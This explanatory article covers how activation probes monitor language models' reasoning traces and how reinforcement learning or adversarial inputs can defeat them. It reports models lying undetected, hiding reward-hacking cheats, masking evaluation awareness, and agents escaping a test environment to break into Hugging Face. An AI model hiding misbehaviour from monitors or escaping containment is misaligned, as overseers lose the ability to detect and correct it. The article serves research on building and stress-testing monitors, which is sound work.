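# Evasion of activation probes on reasoning traces under training or adversarial pressure

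## Reasoning traces, activation probes and the features they read

An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates from a language model's internal states whether some property is present, such as deception, harmful intent or reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the grading). Monitoring a model with a probe takes little extra compute, because the model already computes its internal states to produce text and only the classifier has to be added. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that pick out conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. By their estimates, their preferred design needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 16 billion for a separate monitor model with eight billion parameters. Google DeepMind has since put probes into public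 versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

Evasion means that the probe's score stays low even though the property it is meant to detect is present. Training can cause this by shifting the model's internal states away from the ones the probe learned on, and a person can cause it by writing inputs meant to avoid detection. Reasoning models add another difficulty because they write out their working before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens. Whoever builds the probe has to decide which of the internal states behind that text it should read and how to combine them into one decision.

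### From activation to score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small neural network works on each token's vector separately. In these models, attention can only use earlier tokens, so the vector for token 50 can draw on tokens 1 to 49 but not on token 51.

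An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a trace of 4,000 tokens produces about 33 million numbers at a single layer and 2.6 billion across all of them. They read only layer 31, which they chose by testing candidate layers on training examples they had set aside. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, instead put a probe on each of several layers and trained a final stage to weigh the probes' results.

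The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation, written together as w, plus a constant b, and it computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation. The dot stands for multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the products. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it. Many probes then apply the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor raises a flag when the result exceeds a threshold. Since σ(z) always rises with z, a threshold of 0.5 on the squeezed score is the same rule as a threshold of 0 on the raw one.

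*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two common ways to compute w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until a flat boundary separates labelled examples with the property from those without it, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. The difference-of-means method needs no fitting, because w is just the average activation of the examples with the property minus the average of the rest. Logistic regression centres its scores on zero and the raw difference of means does not, so the scores are on different scales and a threshold chosen for one method is meaningless for the other. A threshold also doesn't reliably carry over from the training data to a new kind of text.

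For that reason, many papers report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but anyone running a monitor still has to set a threshold.

### Turning many tokens into one decision

A linear probe gives one score per activation, and a trace has thousands of activations. The feature is what the probe reads, which can be one position, a summary of many positions, or each reasoning step in turn. Bajwa and Poesio define a probe as a method for finding the weight vector w combined with a rule for pooling tokens.

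An example trace has ten tokens. The fourth and fifth score 0.9, and the others score 0.1. The threshold is 0.5. In the table, n is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the activation of token i, and sᵢ = w·xᵢ + b is its score.

| Feature | Formula | Result in the example | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | sₙ | 0.1 | No |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.26 | No |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0.9 | Yes |
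| Maximum of rolling means, window of k tokens | largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / k | 0.9 for k = 2 | Yes |
| Attention-weighted average | a₁(v·x₁) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | Depends on the weights aᵢ |
| Per-step scores | (r₁, …, rₘ), one for each of m steps | One score per step | Depends on where steps end |

One reason to read only the final token is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's activation is the only one that can draw on the entire sequence. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes it as something like a summary. Whether the model carries the relevant information forward to that position has to be tested. In the example it does not, and the probe misses a burst that ended five tokens earlier.

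The mean weights all tokens equally, which dilutes a short signal. With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation x̄, since (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n = w·x̄ + b. The two results can differ if the probe contains a nonlinear step.

The maximum catches the burst but raises more false alarms, because one outlying token is enough to trigger one. "Maximum" also refers to two different operations. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the highest value separately in each position of the vector, which can build a composite that matches no single token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues do something close to this second operation, on vectors that a small neural network has already transformed.

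A rolling mean averages scores within a sliding window and keeps the highest average, so it equals the maximum when the window is one token and the mean when the window is as long as the trace. In the example, a window of three tokens gives 0.63, which still raises a flag, while a window of five gives 0.42, which does not. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens, and Kramár and colleagues used windows of 10 with attention weights inside each window. The SWiM probe, which *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes, also averages within sliding windows but then takes a weighted average across them that favours high-scoring windows.

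In an attention-weighted average the probe learns which tokens should count. It has two sets of weights, q and v. The vector v does the work that w does in a plain linear probe, and q sets each token's share of the total:

aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ))

The shares add up to 1. If v·x takes the values 0.1 and 0.9 in the ten-token example, the result is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the combined share of the fourth and fifth tokens. Equal shares give p = 0.2 and bring back the mean of 0.26. The probe raises a flag only if q has learned to give those two tokens more than half of the weight. The softmax probe is simpler, with no separate q, and gives larger shares to tokens with higher scores. Kramár and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe learns several directions, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results.

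A monitor can keep a separate score for each step of the reasoning and delay merging them. It can then use the highest score, the latest score, or a pattern over time. This requires a definition of a step. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) splits the trace into sentences and reads the activation at the last token of each. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) splits at a delimiter and uses the delimiter's activation, and *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) uses the activation at the token just before each "Step" marker.

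These choices can change the scores. Splitting the ten-token trace into two steps of five tokens and reading the last token of each gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If the first step is one token longer, both scores are 0.1. The finest-grained option is a score after every token, a sequence that Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a probe trajectory. They compute it from running maxima, so the score at each point depends only on text the model has already produced.

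The choice of feature also matters when training a probe, and the practical advice is to train on whatever the probe will later read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction on last tokens and found that it did worse in every case when applied to all tokens and scored by the maximum. The paper did not try a direction fitted on all tokens, so the result is evidence against a mismatch between training and use, but little evidence against taking the maximum.

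### Where in a reasoning model the probe can read

A monitor can read a reasoning model's activations at four points: the end of the prompt, inside the reasoning trace, at the trace's last token, and in the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reads them at the end of the prompt, at the colon that closes "Let's think step by step:". A flag there leaves time to stop the model before it starts reasoning. At the last token of the trace, the activation can draw on all of the reasoning, and the user still has no answer. By the time a probe reads the answer, the user may already have seen some of it.

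How well a probe works can depend on the position it reads. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines when two small reasoning models settle on whether to call an external tool, using a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and position. Before any reasoning, the AUROC was already above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It then dropped, with a low around 5% of the way into the trace, and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. A tool call is a harmless and clear-cut decision, so these figures will not transfer to deception. The dip is still a problem for a probe that reads a single fixed position, because the same decision became noticeably harder to read within a few sentences.

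Building a pooled feature requires choosing which tokens to pool. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) averages over the trace but not the prompt, whose details vary from case to case and could confuse the probe. In their deception data, Bajwa and Poesio restricted the probe to the assistant's reply because the system prompt explicitly told the model to be honest or deceptive, and a probe with access to those tokens could have scored well just by detecting that word. In their data on high-stakes requests, they also dropped the chat template's formatting tokens, which were identical in every example and made up 53% of the tokens in a training row.

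### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Lowering a probe's threshold raises both its recall and its false positive rate (FPR), so a recall figure means little without the FPR that goes with it. A common measure is recall at 1% FPR, which is the share of bad cases the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag one harmless case in a hundred. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues reached 43% by this measure, against 55% for the best language model they used as a monitor, even though the same family of probes had an average AUROC above 0.91.

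The rarer high-stakes conversations are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose there are 100 high-stakes conversations and 100,000 ordinary ones. At 1% FPR and 43% recall, the monitor flags 1,043 conversations, of which only 43 are high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe cannot be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They recommend using it as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a slower check that takes more compute.

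### Misleading text and misleading activations

Papers on this subject use "obfuscation" for two different failures. Obfuscated reasoning is a trace whose text looks harmless to a person or language model reading it, although the model that wrote it misbehaves. Obfuscated activations are activations that a probe scores as harmless although the behaviour it should detect is present. Neither term, as used here, implies that the model intends to hide anything.

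A reasoning trace can mislead while the activations remain informative. Chan and colleagues show a model that calls a request illegal in its trace, concludes that it should not answer, and then answers. A linear probe on the activations predicted whether such models' answers would be safe better than graduate students or GPT-4.1 did from reading the traces. But sometimes both the trace and the probe fail to reveal a harmful answer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the apparent harmfulness of traces and answers in seven reasoning models and found a mismatch in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on model and dataset. Their probes caught roughly 40% of the harmful answers that followed a safe-looking trace, at a false positive rate of 5%.

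Conversely, a probe can miss deception that is obvious in the text. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model could write openly deceptive text without triggering a deception probe. This drift in the activations arose whether or not the training penalised the model for triggering the probe.

However, a low score does not prove that the activations have changed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to keep nearly all mention of being tested out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations at 11 positions between the user's message and the answer. The best of ten linear probes, applied just before the reasoning began,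 had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four benchmarks, and on two of those it was indistinguishable from guessing. Recognising a test is not misbehaviour, but it is worth monitoring, and here both the reasoning text and the probes were almost useless for detecting it.

The reason is less clear, because Donnelly and colleagues fitted their probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one. Retraining may have moved the signal, or the probes may never have captured it well. The same doubt applies to any report of evasion that lacks a measurement from before the pressure began. Even with nobody trying to evade it, the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues missed 57% of high-stakes cases on ordinary test data at a 1% false positive rate.

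## How training and hostile inputs put pressure on a monitor

A monitor comes under pressure when a process keeps whatever the monitor scores low and discards whatever it scores high. Reinforcement learning does this many thousands of times while changing the model's weights. A user who rewords a request until it gets through does the same by hand, without changing the weights. This makes a large difference for a static probe, which developers train once and then leave unchanged. Training can shift the activations the probe reads, while a user can only select among those the unchanged model can produce.

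### Honesty and concealment both raise the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a reward function gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The most direct way to put a monitor under pressure is to include its score in that number:

R = T − λM

T is the reward for the task, M is the monitor's score, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

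Suppose a model solves coding problems and can trick the tests. Its honest solutions pass 60% of the time, for an average task reward of 0.6, while cheating always passes and earns 1. The monitor scores open cheating at 0.9 and honest work at 0.1.

| Behaviour | T | M | R with λ = 1 | R with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
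| Partly concealed cheating | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Fully concealed cheating | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A model that starts by cheating openly gains from either change. It can do the work honestly, or it can go on cheating in a way that the monitor scores low. Concealed cheating earns more than honest work when

T(cheating) − T(honest) > λ × [M(cheating) − M(honest)]

The left side is the task reward gained by cheating, and the right side is the reward lost to the monitor's penalty. If the monitor can't tell concealed cheating from honest work, the right side is zero, and a higher λ only discourages open cheating. If concealment is partial, a high enough λ does help. In the example, honest work earns more reward than cheating once λ exceeds 1.33. The result therefore depends on the monitor's accuracy on concealed cases, which is hard to measure before training because the model has not produced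 any yet.

Exploration also matters, because a training algorithm can reinforce concealed cheating only if the model sometimes writes responses that contain it.

Many algorithms also limit how far the model can move from the original by subtracting β × KL from the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original model's. If training found the optimal trade-off, it would multiply the original odds of one response over another by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. In the table, fully concealed cheating earns 0.4 more reward than honest work. A model that originally wrote one concealed cheat for every 1,000 honest solutions would therefore write about 55 per 1,000 with β = 0.1, and almost 3,000 per 1,000 with β = 0.05. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, so these figures only illustrate how strongly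 the result can depend on β.

### A lie detector that labels the training data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied detector accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty. They built about 65,000 conversations in which a system prompt lists facts, a user asks about them, and one of two prepared replies contradicts the facts. In one conversation, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. A log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the false reply denies any incident.

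The detector was a logistic regression on the reply's final-token activation in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data and used it to help simulated labellers rank the remaining replies. The labellers valued a truthful reply at 1, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 2, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The setup deliberately rewards undetected lies to imitate reviewers who like a pleasing falsehood when they can't tell it is false.

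How often the models lied depended heavily on the detector's recall. Some of the models were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. Among these, the model trained with a 95%-recall detector lied in 8% of its replies, compared with 93% for the model trained with a 57%-recall detector. The lying rate changed abruptly at a recall of roughly 70 to 75%.

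That is much higher than the rewards alone would suggest. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, and the truth earns 1. Lying should earn more than the truth only if p is below one third. But p was measured on lies that somebody else wrote for the dataset. A model that tries out its own replies can drift toward lies that the detector misses, and its recall on those is far lower. Recall measured before training can therefore give a false sense of safety.

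The results for DPO support this explanation. DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of replies, so the model can't try out replies of its own during training. With a detector at 82% recall, the resulting model lied in 15% of cases, and the rate stayed below 25% for realistic levels of recall.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With recall near 70% and β below 0.05, about 90% of the GRPO models' replies were lies that the detector missed, and raising β brought lying down towards zero. With recall near 91%, β mattered much less. The two detectors differed only in their thresholds, which Cundy and Gleave set for false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, respectively. An operator who raises the threshold to give reviewers fewer false alarms can therefore cause training to produce a model that evades the detector instead of an honest one.

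Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, even when scoring the trained model's replies. Drift in the trained model's activations therefore could not have affected the score, so the evasion must have come from the wording. The evasion was incomplete, since many of the lies scored below the threshold used in training but still well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but produced more false alarms.

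The replies were short and came from models with one to eight billion parameters, so the 70% tipping point should not be assumed to hold for long reasoning traces. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size, which they think could help or hurt detection, since probes tend to become more accurate on larger models but larger models may also learn from fewer examples of a successful lie. The researchers advise using detectors in labelling only with recall above 90%, fixed training pairs, a strong KL penalty and a separate held-out probe for checking.

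### Probe scores as rewards

In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues made a monitor part of the reward. It read the text of the reasoning trace and penalised plans to hack the reward. According to Cundy and Gleave, the traces changed so that they no longer triggered the monitor. This result is the main historical reason for caution about training against any monitor, although it concerns text, not activations.

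A more recent experiment with probes went better. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own false claims. One pair of probes located factual claims in the model's text and estimated which were false. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each suspect claim. Two further probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and the reward was that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. A high probe score therefore raised the reward, whereas the penalty in R = T − λM lowers it, but the model could still have learned to raise the score without fixing its false claims.

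With the monitoring probes and a choice among 32 candidate corrections, the trained model produced 58% fewer false claims than the original. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted, while 35 came from inserting corrections as it wrote, which made the rest of the text more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the claims using web search, so it could look up facts that the probes could not. It was not fully independent, because it had also supplied the labels for the probes.

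Successful corrections, as judged by Gemini, increased steadily over most of the 360 training steps, which suggests that the model did not merely learn to get better scores from the probes. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so the increase did not come from saying less.

Two features of the design probably helped. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its score by changing its own activations. Also, nothing else in the reward favoured false claims, whereas Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth. The advantage of cheating, on the left side of the inequality, was therefore small or zero. A wrong correction that sounded right could still have earned a high score, so there was some incentive to cheat. But the experiment does not show that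 a probe on a frozen copy still works when misbehaviour earns more reward. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and that more training might change that.

The reward never used their monitoring probes. On the trained model's activations, the probe that identified false claims had a recall of 61% and a precision of 88%. Its AUROC on validation data was 0.94, but AUROC and recall aren't comparable, so it is unclear whether training weakened the probe.

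Developers will be tempted to use the method because it is cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

### Choosing among responses and among models

A monitor can also influence a model's output without any change to the weights. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had a model write up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest value of

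R − λS

R was the score from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. S estimated sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It came from a linear probe on the reward model's activations, averaged over all tokens for open-ended answers. λ was set so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

The test for sycophancy used the model's feedback on 300 poems. Some prompts told the model that the user liked the poem, and others that the user disliked it. The more the feedback followed the user's opinion, the more sycophantic the model was judged to be. As the number of candidates rose, sycophancy increased under the original reward and fell under the penalised one. GPT-4 compared the tone of the answers, so the improvement was not just in the probe's own scores.

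Choosing the best of 32 responses puts only mild pressure on the probe. It can make any given response at most 32 times as likely as before, and it leaves the model unchanged for the next prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the last. The result is therefore early evidence that a probe penalty can improve behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether the probe would still work after training.

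Developers can apply the same kind of choice to whole models. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 50 produce honest models, 45 produce models whose misbehaviour the monitor catches, and 5 produce models whose misbehaviour it misses. Discarding every flagged model leaves 55, of which 5 misbehave, so the share of bad models drops from 50% to about 9%. But the monitor has already missed those 5, so running it again won't find them. If the developers adjust the training each time a model is flagged and try again until the monitor flags nothing, the process becomes a slow version of reinforcement learning against the monitor.

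Retraining on flagged samples puts more direct pressure on the monitor. A team might collect the responses that a probe flags, have people write better ones, and train the model to prefer those. Even though no reward includes the probe's score, the probe determines which failures get corrected and which remain. Cundy and Gleave make this point about giving labellers a probe-based alarm, which looks even more innocent but, they say, amounts to the procedure they tested.

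### Rewards on outputs that reshape the trace

A common precaution is to reward only the final output, not the reasoning trace. This removes the direct pressure on the trace, but some pressure can still reach it indirectly. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this can happen, which it calls feedback spillover and credits to Marks and colleagues.

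Penalising a model's outputs can also change its reasoning traces, in two ways. First, the model writes its output after its trace, and what the trace mentions tends to turn up in the output. If training penalises outputs that mention cheating, traces that mention it lead to lower rewards on average, so the algorithm makes them less likely even though no grader has read them. Second, the same weights produce both the trace and the output, so a habit the model learns in one can spread to the other. Either way, the model may stop mentioning that it is cheating but continue to cheat.

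The effect on an activation probe depends on what the probe had learned to recognise. If it responded mainly to words about cheating, it loses its signal when those words disappear. A probe that picked up something closer to the behaviour itself might still work. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the deception probe became less reliable even without a penalty for triggering it, which is another reason not to assume that output-only training is neutral.

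Keeping graders away from the trace has also proved difficult. In a 2026 report, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster versions. It found no clear drop in how well monitors could read the traces, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

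Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Researchers who evaluate a probe on a released model therefore can't assume that its reasoning traces developed without training pressure, even if the developer intended that.

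### Users who try many inputs

An attacker using hostile inputs leaves the model and the probe unchanged and looks for harmful requests that the probe misses. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests, and a user sends 100 of them. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals, so the chance can be higher. At a strict threshold, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues already missed more than half of high-stakes cases, so an attacker would need few attempts to evade it.

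On the same assumptions, the search leaves a record of 99 flags on average before the user's first success. A monitor that counts flags per account, instead of judging each conversation separately, can act long before the hundredth attempt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a step in this direction for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been marked as potentially high risk. It also ran automated attacks against the model and checked that attacks found in earlier rounds no longer worked.

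These measures concern the model's refusals and do not show that a probe, which has its own weaknesses, would resist the same inputs. Cundy and Gleave's detector, for example, relied partly on how a reply was phrased, and adversarial wording could fool it. Hostile text can also arrive in a web page or document that the model reads during a task, and then there may be no suspicious account to watch.

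### What a model has learned about monitoring

Models read about monitoring in their training text, including research papers on how it works. In principle a model could draw on this knowledge without any reward for evasion. Two experiments tested that by adding such information to the training text:

- Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that training gpt-oss-120b on documents about a monitor that reads reasoning traces raised its undetected deception from 1.7% to 25.7% of responses.
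- In *Out of Context Obfuscation*, three models that had learned to hide adverse drug findings did not evade a lie-detection probe on the strength of general facts about it alone.

Much of the contrast may come from the difference in monitors. A model that knows somebody reads its trace can use the familiar skill of leaving things out of the text. It can know that a probe exists without knowing which activations to change or how.

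Even with text, a model can use its knowledge only if it can control what it writes in its trace. For a while, such control seemed rare. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on a study of more than 13 models that had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it added at most four percentage points. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made control harder. But by September, OpenAI had found that Astra could control its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

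A model may also look beyond the scenario it has been given and reason about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. OpenAI calls this metagaming and does not regard it as harmful in itself. But a model needs some such reasoning to evade a monitor deliberately, and OpenAI warns that the reasoning may not stay visible in the trace as training continues.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's stated policy is still to avoid grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, but this has not kept the traces as informative as before. In its *Safety overview*, the company says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its trace, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to. OpenAI stresses that its evidence for evasion comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated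 text. However, a passage from Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in the standard evaluations. The company concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the trace.

Activation probes form the first layer of OpenAI's system for monitoring all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and a further layer can investigate the full transcript and call in a person.

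OpenAI tested the system by replaying records from July 2026, when its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the live system flagged it within 15 minutes. Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. No one had trained the July agents against the new monitors, so the replay tested detection but not resistance to pressure.

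The pressure on the probes depends on what staff do after an alarm. If they investigate and fix a network setting, they put almost no pressure on the probes. If they change the reward and repeat the run until the alarms stop, they are using the probes to help select the model, even if the probe scores never enter a reward.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described checks on how well monitors can read a model, both during training and before deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements on 16 November with four outside organisations, which will examine part of this process. Apollo Research will assess whether training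 gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues carried out their work on probe rewards, will study the internal states of models during training.

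## Measuring how well a probe resists evasion

A probe's score can drop during training because the model has become more honest, because it has learned to evade the probe, or because its activations have drifted for reasons unrelated to the probe. Recall alone can't distinguish these cases, so a good test also measures the model's behaviour and compares several models and probes.

### Recall with an honest margin of error

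Evaluations usually start with recall at a 1% FPR, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use and can hide much of the damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well static probes work after developers update the underlying model. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at 1% FPR fell by almost 12 percentage points.

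The harmless outputs used to set the threshold should come from the changed model, because training may have shifted their scores too. A threshold carried over from the original model might now flag 0.1% or 10% of harmless outputs. An operator who doesn't plan to recalibrate should also report both rates at the old threshold, since the deployed monitor will use it.

Measuring a low false positive rate (FPR) requires many harmless examples. If a probe flags 3 of 300, its measured FPR is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Differences within that range can change the result. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, by Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), a detector for SQL, a database query language, had 0% recall on ordinary text at a 1% FPR and 100% at a 2% FPR. Cundy and Gleave set their thresholds on about 300 validation examples and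 note that they would have needed thousands to tell the strictest settings apart.

A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain the recall estimate is. The tester samples the test cases at random with replacement, drawing as many as the original set contains, then resets the threshold and recomputes recall. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Bailey and colleagues resample both the cases used to set the threshold and those used to measure recall. Outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. A hierarchical bootstrap can avoid this by resampling the prompts first and then the outputs for each prompt.

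### Whether the misbehaviour is still there

Recall doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. The table gives invented numbers for four models, each tested on 100 harmful requests.

| Invented model | Harmful outputs | Harmful and unflagged | Recall | Evasion rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| A | 60 | 45 | 25% | 45% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 10% | 9% |
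| C | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |

In model A, the probe catches 15 of 60 harmful outputs, a recall of 25%. The 45 it misses mean that evasion succeeds on 45% of prompts. Recall is even lower for model B, but B produces only a fifth as many undetected harmful outputs as A, and no more than it did before training. Model C no longer produces harmful outputs, so its recall is undefined. Some test scripts count every response to a harmful prompt as harmful and would report a recall of zero for C, which is not evidence of evasion.

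Small samples also make recall uncertain. With 15 flags among 60 harmful outputs, a 95% interval for A's recall runs from roughly 15% to 37%, even if the threshold is exactly right. With only one flag among ten harmful outputs, B's recall is nearly meaningless, and the evasion rate is the better figure to report.

The tester also has to check that the model still misbehaves competently. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) used reinforcement learning to test whether models could produce harmful answers without triggering a probe. A separate model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and Gupta and Jenner did not count a run as successful evasion if the average grade was below 2.5. In one run, the probe's recall fell to zero, but the answers averaged the lowest possible grade, so recall alone would have wrongly suggested that the evasion was a complete success.

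A fall in the harmfulness of a model's answers can be equally misleading. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to lower the scores of harmfulness probes. When the probes were static, the penalty fell to zero but the answers stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmfulness did fall, but many answers were disrupted text and at most 1% were explicit refusals. The models still did well on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so only reading the answers to harmful prompts would have revealed the problem.

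Cundy and Gleave's dataset does not measure reply quality, but they observed that replies became formulaic when the KL penalty was very weak. A real user might have rejected those replies whether or not they were true.

### Static probe, retrained probe and control model

Testing a static probe shows whether the monitor already in place still works. Retraining the probe on the changed model's activations shows whether they still contain a signal that a probe of the same kind can learn. If the static probe fails and the retrained one works, the signal is still present but the model represents it differently. If both fail, the signal may be gone, or it may have taken a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

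Retraining or realigning a probe sometimes restores what it lost, but not always. Duan retrained probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), unchanged probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and realigning them restored their access to the model's information. The same paper describes a separate failure in which newly trained probes also lost accuracy, and concludes that the information itself had disappeared.

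How well a retrained probe performs depends on the examples used to retrain it. Gupta and Jenner trained one model to evade a probe only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. They then retrained the probe using only the new model's outputs for prompts without the trigger. The retrained probe did slightly better than the static one, but its recall on outputs for prompts with the trigger still fell as the pressure increased. An auditor who doesn't know about the trigger would also lack triggered examples for retraining. Evaluators should therefore report whether the retrained probe was trained on any examples of the concealed behaviour.

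None of these comparisons shows that the monitor caused the change. Showing that requires a control model that starts from the same weights and trains on the same task for the same number of steps, but without the monitor's score in its reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that recall is 90% before training, 25% for the model trained against the monitor and 70% for the control. Then training on the task alone would probably account for about 20 of the 65 percentage points lost.

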